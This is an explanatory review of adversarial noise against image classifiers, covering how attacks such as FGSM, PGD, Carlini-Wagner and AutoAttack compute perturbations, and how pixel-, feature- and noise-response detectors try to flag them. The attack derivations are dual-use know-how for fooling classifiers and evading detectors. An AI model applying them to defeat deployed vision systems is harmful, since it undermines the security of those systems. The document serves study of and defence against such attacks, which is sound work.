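# Adversarial noise: whether it can be detected, and how far adversarial training protects against it

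## What adversarial noise is and how it is computed

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-studied targets are image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. The attacker slightly raises or lowers the colour values of the pixels. For example, an altered picture of a panda still looks like a panda to a person, but the classifier labels it as some other animal. The added pattern is called adversarial noise, or an adversarial perturbation, although usually little of it is random, because the attacker computes it from a model.

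The problem is older than deep learning. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and others noted that spammers could get past linear spam filters by adding "good words" to their messages. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep neural networks and gave adversarial examples their name. For every network and image they tried, they could produce a nearly identical image that the network misclassified. The weakness has persisted as architectures have changed. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, describe vision transformers, a newer family of image models, as vulnerable in much the same way as the older convolutional networks. Theorists are still studying convolutional networks too, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*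 (2026).

Defenders have mostly either built detectors, which flag inputs they classify as perturbed, or used adversarial training, which trains the model on perturbed inputs computed against it as it learns. Both approaches need a definition of a "small" perturbation.

### Norms and budgets

The clean image x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the perturbation δ is a list of the same length. The model receives x + δ. Images in CIFAR-10, a research collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x and δ each have 3,072 entries.

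Without a limit on δ the exercise would be pointless, since the attacker could swap the panda for a real photograph of something else. Researchers therefore fix a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of δ, and a budget ε, and they require ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Three norms are in common use:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single entry, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. Every entry may change, each by at most ε.
- ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²). It allows many tiny changes or a few larger ones.
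- ℓ0 counts the entries that change at all, however much they change. For colour images Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count pixels instead, and a pixel counts once if any of its three colours differs.

A perturbation budget can't be interpreted without knowing its norm. An ℓ∞ perturbation that uses its full budget of 8/255 on every entry of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. A common ℓ2 budget for the same images is 0.5, which is about 2.3/255 per entry if the attacker spreads it evenly. Carlini and Wagner warn that none of the three norms perfectly measures what people see. For example, shifting a whole picture by one pixel can cause a very large ℓ2 change that a viewer would hardly notice.

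Computers store each colour value in an image as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. On a CIFAR-10 thumbnail, this adds at most a faint grain, which is easiest to see when the original and altered images alternate on a screen. The usual budget for ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs in 1,000 classes, is 4/255, or four levels, which most viewers would not notice.

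Researchers dispute whether 8/255 is a sensible budget. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, reports this setting most often. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that this budget is so unrealistically strong that even simple detectors catch the resulting images almost every time. Much smaller changes fool undefended networks. When Carlini and Wagner pushed a CIFAR-10 classifier to a randomly chosen wrong label, the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.013, a little over three levels. On ImageNet it averaged about 0.006, or one and a half levels.

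### Why calculated noise works where random noise fails

Random noise of the same size does almost nothing to most classifiers, and the simplest possible model shows why. Suppose a classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, and picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Adding δ moves the score by w·δ = Σ wᵢδᵢ. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget gives every δᵢ the full size ε and the sign of wᵢ. All the terms then push the same way, and the score moves by

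ε Σ |wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁.

For example, if w has 3,072 weights of equal size and ‖w‖₂ = 1, each weight has size 1/√3072, about 0.018, and ‖w‖₁ = √3072, about 55.4. With ε = 8/255, the attacker shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, about 1.74. If coin flips set the signs of δ instead, the terms mostly cancel, and the shift has mean zero and standard deviation ε‖w‖₂, about 0.031. The two perturbations have exactly the same size in all three norms, but the attacker's has 55 times the effect of a typical random one.

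The gap between calculated and random noise widens with the number of entries in the input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that if the weights have average size m and the input has n entries, the worst perturbation moves the score by εmn, which grows with n even though no single entry changes by more than ε. For a 299 × 299-pixel image, a common input size for ImageNet models, the same unit-length, equal-weight calculation gives a factor of about 518 between the two kinds of noise.

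*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general result for other norms. Under a budget ε in the ℓp norm, the largest possible value of w·δ is ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The smallest perturbation that brings x to the decision boundary therefore has ℓp norm |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q. In the example above, a point with a score of 1 is at a Euclidean distance of 1 from the boundary, but a change of 1/55.4 per entry, less than five levels out of 255, is enough to reach it.

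Real networks are not linear, so this is only a guide, though a fairly good one. Szegedy and colleagues tested networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Calculated perturbations averaging about 0.06 reduced the targeted network's accuracy to 0%. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, which left the digits hardly readable, accuracy was still 51%.

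In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved theorems that make this observation precise. Let r be the Euclidean distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary, and let d be the number of entries in the image. For a linear classifier, noise in a random direction has to be about √d · r long before it changes the label, with high probability and up to constant factors. The same holds for a nonlinear classifier if its boundary is flat enough near the image, and they found that the estimate fits deep networks closely. An earlier calculation, in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), illustrates the size of the constants. For one linear classifier with d = 2,500, and so √d = 50, robustness to random noise was at least 15 times robustness to adversarial noise.

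In an intermediate case that may matter more for security, the attacker can move only within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions but searches it for the worst direction. Fawzi and colleagues showed that the noise then needs a length of about √(d/m) · r to change the classification. If m is 1% of d, this is only ten times the minimum length, and the noise may still be too small to see. An attacker therefore does not need full control of the input, and a model that withstands random noise may have no protection against noise that is even slightly directed.

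It is less clear how far the linear picture explains deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this premise using the fact that many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into regions and apply a different linear function in each. If the linear account were literally true, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. The paper found that they did not, and that the adversarial direction crossed more region boundaries than a random one. This is strong evidence against the literal account, but networks could still be approximately linear, because a path made of many short straight pieces can be nearly straight. Carlini and Wagner measured the score of the attacker's chosen class along the line from the clean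 image to the adversarial one and found it close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9.

### The fast gradient sign method

For a network the attacker has no single weight vector w, but the gradient does the same job. Let L(x, y) be the loss, the quantity that training drives down, which is large when the model gives the correct label y a low probability. Its gradient g = ∇ₓL(x, y) records how fast the loss rises as each entry of x increases. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training, delivers g in one pass through the network. For small δ,

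L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ,

which is the linear example again with g in place of w. The best choice under an ℓ∞ budget is

δ = ε · sign(g).

In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keeps only the signs, multiplies them by ε, adds the result to the image and clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. To steer the model towards a particular wrong label, the attacker instead subtracts ε times the sign of the gradient of that label's loss.

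Because logistic regression is linear, one step gives the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset, and the attack at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The digits stay legible at that ε because MNIST images are almost pure black and white. For deep networks, one step only approximates the worst case, and the approximation gets worse as ε grows because the gradient at x describes the loss at x + δ less accurately.

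### Projected gradient descent

The obvious repair is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, became the standard form of this idea after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it for both attack and training. It starts at a random point x⁰ within the budget and repeats

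xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves the point back to the nearest allowed one. For ℓ∞ the projection is trivial: any entry that has drifted more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit, and any entry outside the range from 0 to 1 goes back to the edge. Despite the word "descent" the attack climbs, since it raises the loss.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2 levels, with 7 steps in training and 20 in their hardest test. The extra steps made the attack more effective. One network that they had trained against PGD correctly classified 56.1% of test images under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

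This kind of loss surface has many separate peaks, so PGD could in principle stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, which was too optimistic as a general rule. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can shrink to zero when a model is very confident.

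### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD fixes the size of the perturbation and maximises the damage. The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 turns this round: it fixes the damage, a chosen wrong label t, and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes it. In its ℓ2 form it minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), with x′ = ½(tanh(u) + 1),

where

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

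The values Z(x′)ᵢ are the logits, the raw class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. The attack proceeds as follows.

1. The attacker replaces the image by the variable u. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, x′ stays a valid image whatever value u takes, and the attack needs no clipping.
2. For a given constant c, a standard optimiser adjusts u to reduce the sum. The first term pulls x′ towards the original. The second falls as the target class gains on its strongest rival, and it stops falling once the target leads by κ.
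3. A binary search adjusts c. If c is too small, the optimiser stays near the original and the label does not change. If c is too large, the label changes but the perturbation is bigger than it has to be.
4. The attacker rounds the result to whole colour levels and, if rounding has spoiled it, repairs it by changing single values.

Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search, with up to 10,000 optimiser steps each, when they compared versions of the attack. The attack is typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ℓ2 attacks, though no run took more than a few minutes per image. Much of its strength comes from the choice of f. They compared seven candidate functions, and the best produced perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst, cross-entropy, which earlier work had suggested most often.

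The parameter κ sets how confidently the model misclassifies the perturbed image. At κ = 0, the image barely crosses into the target class. A larger κ makes the perturbation somewhat bigger and places the image deeper inside that class, which can help it fool other models and get past detectors.

They also built versions for the other two norms. The ℓ0 version runs the ℓ2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributes least, and repeats until the attack fails. On CIFAR-10, it changed an average of 13 of the 1,024 pixels when the target label was random. The ℓ∞ version penalises every entry of δ above a threshold and keeps lowering the threshold. On ImageNet, it could make the classifier output any label they chose by flipping only the lowest bit of each colour value.

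### AutoAttack

A badly tuned attack makes a defence look stronger than it is, so Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy loss and the other a loss built from ratios of logit differences. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

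### What the attacker knows

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack all need gradients. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) extends the term to classifiers protected by a detector, where a white-box attacker also knows the detector's parameters and tries to fool both at once. The paper's oblivious attacker doesn't know there is a detector and computes the perturbation against the classifier alone, which makes an oblivious attack the easiest test for a detector. An adaptive attack is one designed against the particular defence.

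Researchers use the term "black-box access" in different ways. In Carlini and Wagner's 2017 definition, the attacker knows which defence is in place and how it was trained, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. Other researchers mean that the attacker can submit inputs and read the scores, which is the kind of access Square Attack uses.

Black-box attacks are feasible largely because a perturbation computed against one model often fools another, which is called transfer. An attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, runs a white-box attack on it, usually with a high κ, and submits the perturbed inputs to the target. Szegedy and colleagues observed transfer in 2013, even between networks trained on separate halves of the data, but it was uneven. Perturbations computed for one of their small digit-recognition networks caused a 20.3% error rate on a second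 network of similar design, while those computed for the second caused only a 6.6% error rate on the first.

Transferred perturbations are also weaker than those computed on the target network itself. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% when seven-step PGD was computed on the network itself, to 64.2% when it was computed on an independently trained copy, and only to 86.0% when it was computed on a copy trained only on clean images. A defence tested only with transferred perturbations can therefore look much better than it is.

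### Measuring accuracy and detection

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly under every attack tried within a stated budget. An image that the model gets wrong without any perturbation counts as a failure, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Counting image by image matters because different attacks succeed on different images. On one CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack alone left 20.44% of images correctly classified, and the best of the gradient attacks left 32.34%. All four parts of AutoAttack together left 18.50%. Any such figure is an upper bound on the network's accuracy under attack, because a better attack can only lower it.

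Evaluating a detector requires both its true-positive rate, which is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of clean inputs it flags by mistake. Most detectors compute a suspicion score and flag inputs that score above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. One rate is not enough to judge a detector because, as Carlini and Wagner observe in their 2017 paper, a detector that flags everything has a true-positive rate of 100% but is useless. A detector that guesses at random has equal rates.

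They add that in practice the false-positive rate would probably have to be well below 1%. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% will catch 95 of the 100 adversarial inputs in a set of 100,000, but it will also flag 4,995 clean ones. About 98% of its alarms will be false.

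## Detecting a single perturbed input

A detector does not have the original of a suspect image, so it can only compare the image with what its designers measured beforehand on clean images and, usually, on adversarial ones. Researchers have found differences between clean and adversarial images in the pixels, in the features the network computes from them, and in how adding random noise to the image changes the network's output. Except where noted, the results in this section come from oblivious attacks, which do not take the detector into account.

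Many of these results are values of the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots a detector's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, a detector with a high value may still catch few attacks when its false-positive rate has to stay below 1%.

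### Traces in the pixels

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so natural images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Principal component analysis finds these directions and ranks them by variance. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 principal components. The leading components describe broad areas of light and dark, and the trailing ones describe fine patterns that clean images almost never contain. An attacker who wants to keep the noise invisible can't change the leading components much. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) gives this as the intuitive reason adversarial noise sits mainly in the trailing ones.

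Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, built a detector on this difference. It converts the image into its principal components and divides each coefficient by that coefficient's standard deviation on clean training images, so a small disturbance in a direction where clean images barely vary produces a large value. The suspicion score is the variance of the trailing coefficients, from the 2,500th onward for CIFAR-10. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 100% for FGSM images with a step of 10/255 and 92.8% for images from an iterative attack with steps of 1/255.

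On MNIST, every FGSM image scored more than ten billion standard deviations above the clean average. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the blank border around the digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel had computed their score from the 700th component onward, and the last 74 of the 784 components consist almost entirely of border pixels, which are practically always zero in clean images. The detector was mostly detecting changes to the border, so its MNIST result is little evidence of how well it works on photographs.

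Steganalysis, the search for hidden messages in images, can also help detect adversarial noise. Hiding a message typically changes many pixel values by one level, which is roughly what a weak ℓ∞ attack does. A steganalysis detector subtracts each pixel from its neighbour and counts how often each pair of successive differences occurs. In a clean image of sky, a difference of zero nearly always follows another zero. Scattered changes of one level break up these runs and spread the counts across more pairs. A classifier trained on the counts can detect this shift even when no single pixel looks wrong.

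A third way to examine the pixels is through their frequency spectrum. The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites each colour channel as a sum of waves, from gradual changes across the whole picture to sharp changes between adjacent pixels. According to *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021), AutoAttack perturbations leave no obvious signs in the pixels but change the spectrum systematically. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues used a detector based on the spectrum in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*. It discards the phase of each wave and passes the strengths to a standard classifier, such as a random forest, trained on clean and attacked images. A second version does the same with feature maps, the image-like grids of numbers inside the network.

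### How the attack, the budget and the resolution matter

The pixel version detected every AutoAttack image at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Lorenz and colleagues don't give false-positive rates, only F1 scores, which combine missed attacks with false alarms. If their test sets contained equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the false-positive rates can be calculated. The table gives the results for the pixel version with a random forest on CIFAR-10.

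| AutoAttack budget | Images that fooled the classifier | Adversarial images flagged | Clean images flagged (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% | about 8% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 99.7% | about 16% |
| 2/255 | 94% | 90% | about 28% |
| 1/255 | 56% | 74% | about 38% |

Detection gets worse in both columns as the budget shrinks. Even at 8/255, a false-positive rate of 8% is far too high for a working system.

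The choice of attack mattered even more. DeepFool looks for the nearest decision boundary by repeatedly treating the classifier as linear. Like the Carlini-Wagner attack, it makes the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Both attacks fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier every time. The pixel detector flagged 57% of the Carlini-Wagner images but, by the same calculation, about 56% of the clean ones, so it was barely better than chance. It did no better on DeepFool, and the feature-map version was also close to chance on both attacks.

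At a fixed perturbation budget, AutoAttack was easier to detect in larger images. On ImageNet at 8/255, the pixel version flagged 89% of attacked images at 32 × 32 pixels, 96% at 64 × 64 and 99% at 128 × 128, but the implied false-positive rate was above 30% at all three sizes. At 128 × 128, the feature-map version flagged 99.7% of attacked images and only about 3% of clean ones. Detection of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images stayed near chance at every size.

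But an attacker can lower the budget as resolution rises. On the 128 × 128 images, AutoAttack still fooled the undefended classifier every time at 1/255, and the feature-map detector caught 93% of the attacked images but also flagged roughly 38% of the clean ones. Higher resolution therefore helps the defender only against an attacker who uses more noise than the attack needs.

These results support the complaint that AutoAttack at 8/255 is a poor model of a careful attacker. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, cites easy detection as one reason for choosing a different main test. The results are weaker evidence against robust accuracy as a measure, because Lorenz and colleagues attacked a network without adversarial training, while RobustBench ranks networks built to resist attack. AutoAttack also isn't designed to hide the perturbation.

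### Traces in the features

A tiny perturbation to the pixels can change the label only if its effect becomes large somewhere inside the network. Feature-based detectors look for this larger effect.

The simplest of them is kernel density, which Reuben Feinman and others proposed in 2017. Let φ(x) be the features in the network's last hidden layer. The detector takes the training images of the class that the network has just predicted and averages

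exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / s² )

over them, where s sets how quickly the influence of a training image fades with distance. If the network calls an image a dog but its features lie far from those of the training dogs, the average is low and the detector flags the image.

Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, which *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) introduced for this purpose, uses the growth in the number of neighbours instead of their closeness. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside it. In a solid block, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies the number by eight. The growth rate thus reveals the dimension of the data around a point. With distances r₁ to r_k from x to its k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

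LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹.

Clean images tend to lie on comparatively low-dimensional surfaces in feature space, and adversarial perturbations tend to push images off them, which raises the estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality. However, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found this signal ineffective when the attacker had computed the perturbation on a different network. They also report limits when the attack's confidence setting, κ, varies.

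The third method measures the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much clean data vary in each direction. If clean features have a standard deviation of 4 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a displacement of 2 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first direction and 400 in the second. The method applies the idea behind Hendrycks and Gimpel's pixel detector to features inside the network. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) turned it into a full detector.

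1. **Preparation.** The designers run the training images through the finished classifier. At the end of each block of layers they average every feature map down to one number. For each layer ℓ they then compute the mean μ_c of these numbers for every class c, and a single covariance matrix Σ that all classes share.
2. **Input.** The detector receives an image x of unknown origin and computes its features f(x) at every chosen layer.
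3. **Computation.** At each layer it finds the nearest class and shifts the image slightly in the direction that brings it closer to that class, which in their tests widened the gap between normal and abnormal images. It then computes the score M_ℓ = −min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c). An image far from every class gets a very negative score. The final score is a weighted sum over layers, Σ α_ℓ M_ℓ, with weights from a logistic regression trained on clean and adversarial examples.
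4. **Threshold.** The operator chooses the cut-off from clean images, for example the value that 95% of them exceed, which fixes the false-positive rate at 5%.
5. **Output.** The detector accepts the image if its score is above the cut-off and flags it otherwise.

Lee and colleagues compared the three kinds of detector on a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. In the table, BIM is FGSM repeated in small steps, essentially PGD without the random start. The kernel-density detector also used the classifier's confidence. All values are AUROC in percent.

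| Detector | Trained on the same attack: FGSM / BIM / DeepFool / Carlini-Wagner | Trained on FGSM only: BIM / DeepFool / Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 81 / 82 / 81 / 56 | 16 / 77 / 56 |
| LID | 99.7 / 96 / 89 / 82 | 95 / 72 / 78 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.9 / 99.6 / 92 / 96 | 99 / 78 / 94 |

The Mahalanobis detector did best throughout, including on the minimal perturbations that the frequency detector could not tell from clean images. It also worked fairly well on attacks it had not been trained on, although its AUROC on DeepFool fell to 78%. After training on FGSM, the kernel-density detector scored BIM images as *more* normal than clean ones, so its AUROC of 16% on BIM was far worse than guessing. Performance on one attack can therefore be a bad guide to performance on another. The 96% for Carlini-Wagner is an AUROC, as the paper's results table shows, although the introduction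 presents it as a detection rate at 5% false positives, which would be a stronger claim.

### How the output responds to random noise

Random noise has little effect on the label a network gives a clean image, but *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) found that it tends to push an adversarial image's scores back towards the correct label. An adversarial image is usually very close to its original. In the paper's CIFAR-10 tests at a perturbation size of 8/255, it was only about 7.5% as far from the original as from the nearest other image in the dataset. The network favours the original class in regions that lie in most directions around the adversarial image, so random noise tends to move the image towards them. The effect is usually too weak to restore the correct label, but a statistical test can measure it.

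The test needs only the logits Z(x), the classifier's raw class scores for an input x. Suppose the classifier labels x as y. Then y has the highest score, so the gap Z(x)_z − Z(x)_y is negative for every other class z.

1. **Noisy copies.** It makes copies x + η of the input with random noise η. Roth and colleagues drew uniform, Gaussian and two-valued noise at several strengths, with 256 copies for each combination.
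2. **Shift.** For every class z, it computes how far the gap moves on average when the noise is added.
3. **Standardisation.** Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so it subtracts the average shift for clean training images of class y and divides by the standard deviation. The result is ḡ(y, z).
4. **Threshold.** Each pair of classes has its own threshold τ(y, z), which the designers set on held-out images to keep false positives below a chosen rate, such as 1%.
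5. **Output.** The test flags the input if ḡ(y, z) reaches τ(y, z) for at least one class z. Each kind of noise gives its own verdict, and the majority decides. The class that exceeds its threshold by most is the test's guess at the true label.

For example, suppose a perturbed picture of a cat has a logit of 12 for "dog" and 9 for "cat". With noise added, the logits average 11 and 10, so the gap (cat minus dog) moves from −3 to −1, a shift of 2. If the gap for clean dog pictures shifts by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then ḡ is (2 − 0.2)/0.5 = 3.6. With a threshold of 3, the test flags the picture and suggests "cat".

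On five ImageNet networks under PGD at 2/255, the test detected between 99.6% and 99.9% of adversarial images, with false-positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it detected 99.1% at a false-positive rate of 0.2% on the best network and 93.8% at 1.4% on the smallest. Varying the number of PGD steps from 10 to 1,000 made almost no difference. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the test detected 91.6% at a false-positive rate of 4.8%.

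Feature squeezing, a simpler test of behaviour, compares the prediction on the image with the prediction on a coarser copy that has fewer colour levels or some blurring. Roth and colleagues quote a detection rate of 64% for PGD on ImageNet, at 5% false positives. On CIFAR-10 it caught all the Carlini-Wagner images but only 55% of the PGD ones, so neither test was better against every attack.

Roth and colleagues also found that adversarial images lay farther from the nearest decision boundary than clean ones, at an average distance of 0.37 against 0.27, so closeness to a boundary doesn't explain why noise shifts their scores more. The test's main drawback is computation, since the network has to process every noisy copy, although Roth and colleagues could cut the time about tenfold by using only the best kind of noise. The test also assumes that the attacker hasn't manipulated how the scores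 respond to noise, and later attacks that targeted this response defeated it.

### Whether the perturbation is really noise

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that the perturbation carries information about the classes, whereas the detectors so far treat it as foreign to the data. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, which is broader than the inner values of a network. For two classes with labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed δ for each image. A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label well on clean data, but a small perturbation can reverse its correlation with the label.

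Their main experiment tested whether such features exist in real images. They took a CIFAR-10 training image, say of a dog, perturbed it slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and relabelled it "cat", although it still looked like a dog. They did the same for the whole training set, then trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

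If the perturbations were meaningless, the new network should have learned nothing useful. With randomly chosen target classes, it classified 63.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. In a harder version, each class had a fixed target, so all dogs were labelled "cat". A network that learned the visible shapes would then label clean dogs as cats and get nearly everything wrong, but the new network still classified 43.7% of clean images correctly. On a simplified version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones.

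This is strong evidence that many perturbations contain patterns that distinguish the classes. These patterns also explain why perturbations transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues found that perturbations made for the original network most often fooled the architectures that learned most from the relabelled images.

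The result has limits, some of which Ilyas and colleagues point out. A small part of the accuracy with random targets may come from visible features that the perturbation strengthened slightly. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a network but from which a new network learns nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights, and distinguishes them from perturbations that use features of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the features are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

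The word "noise" therefore describes how the perturbation looks to a person, but often not what it contains. Clean images contain non-robust features too. A clean image of a cat has the faint cat patterns that the attacker added to the dog, so a detector cannot treat their presence alone as proof of an attack.

An example with two features and invented numbers illustrates what remains detectable after an attack. Feature A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Feature B averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. B is the better predictor because its averages lie two standard deviations from zero, compared with one for A, and the best classifier gives it 40 times the weight of A. A typical member of the positive class has A = 1 and B = 0.1, for a score of 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. An attacker who lowers B by 0.2 and leaves A unchanged turns the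 score into −3 and changes the label.

In the altered input, B is now exactly average for the negative class. Only A is out of place, by two standard deviations, which gives a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4. About 13% of clean inputs lie at least that far from the nearest class average, so a detector that relies on this distance would have to flag all of them to catch this one. The attack is revealed by the mismatch between B, which the attacker changed, and A, which still fits the old class. Roth's test uses such a mismatch, and its designers note that it works whatever the origin of adversarial examples, as long as the attack leaves a regular trace.

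Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this model, with two bell-shaped classes in many dimensions. They prove that vulnerability comes from the difference between the Euclidean distance used to measure the attacker's perturbation and the Mahalanobis distance used by the classifier. For a fixed total variance, vulnerability is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions. In directions of low variance, a small perturbation has a large effect on the classifier. Detectors based on principal components or Mahalanobis distance are also most sensitive in these directions. This helps explain how a perturbation can carry real class information and still look statistically abnormal.

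### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors use the same kinds of signal on newer networks. *PROTEGO* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adapted feature detection to vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches and collect information from all of them in one list of numbers, the class token, which they use to choose the label. The detector, Protego, is a single linear layer trained on class tokens from clean and attacked images. Across three transformers and six attacks on ImageNet, its AUROC ranged from 92% to 100%, compared with 62% to 90% for LID.

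However, the attacks were fairly easy to detect. For FGSM, BIM and PGD, Wu and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet limit. They write that Protego withstands adaptive attacks and unseen attack methods, but they report no experiments on either. They also acknowledge that Protego transfers poorly between models.

Because detectors can transfer poorly between models, one that uses a network's features may become useless when that network is replaced. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) measures how severe this problem can be and proposes a remedy. Its detector condenses the features from four stages of a network into four lists of 128 numbers and learns how the lists normally relate to each other. When a new network arrives, the detector stays fixed. Small added layers learn to translate the new network's features into the form the detector was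 trained on, using the old network's features for the same image as a guide.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three changes of network on three datasets, using attacks that tried to fool the classifier and the detector together. The detector's average AUROC was 87.7% with translation, 84.0% when they trained a new detector from scratch, and 29.9% when they reused the old one unchanged. A value so far below 50% means the old detector tended to rank clean images as more suspicious than adversarial ones. The worst result came from a move to a different family of networks, and it was probably due in part to connecting layers that had kept their random starting values.

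The detector was trained only on PGD images, but it kept an AUROC of 83.6% on FGSM and 88.5% on an attack modelled on Carlini and Wagner's. Its advantage over retraining disappeared when only 1% of the data was available for the new network, and the method has to run both the old and the new network on every image. At a fixed threshold it sorted only 70.8% of inputs correctly, so even with an AUROC near 88% it is still far from usable as an alarm.

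Reported detection rates should be read with caution, as a re-test of an older detector shows. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) re-tested AmI, a 2018 detector for face recognition. AmI strengthens the neurons linked to recognisable facial features, weakens the others, and flags the image if the label changes. Its designers had reported detection rates of 85% to 98%. Ma and Ye obtained only 19% to 66% with the default settings, and matched the original rates only by retuning one setting for almost every attack. The original test set also contained no clean images, so the designers could not have measured false positives with it.

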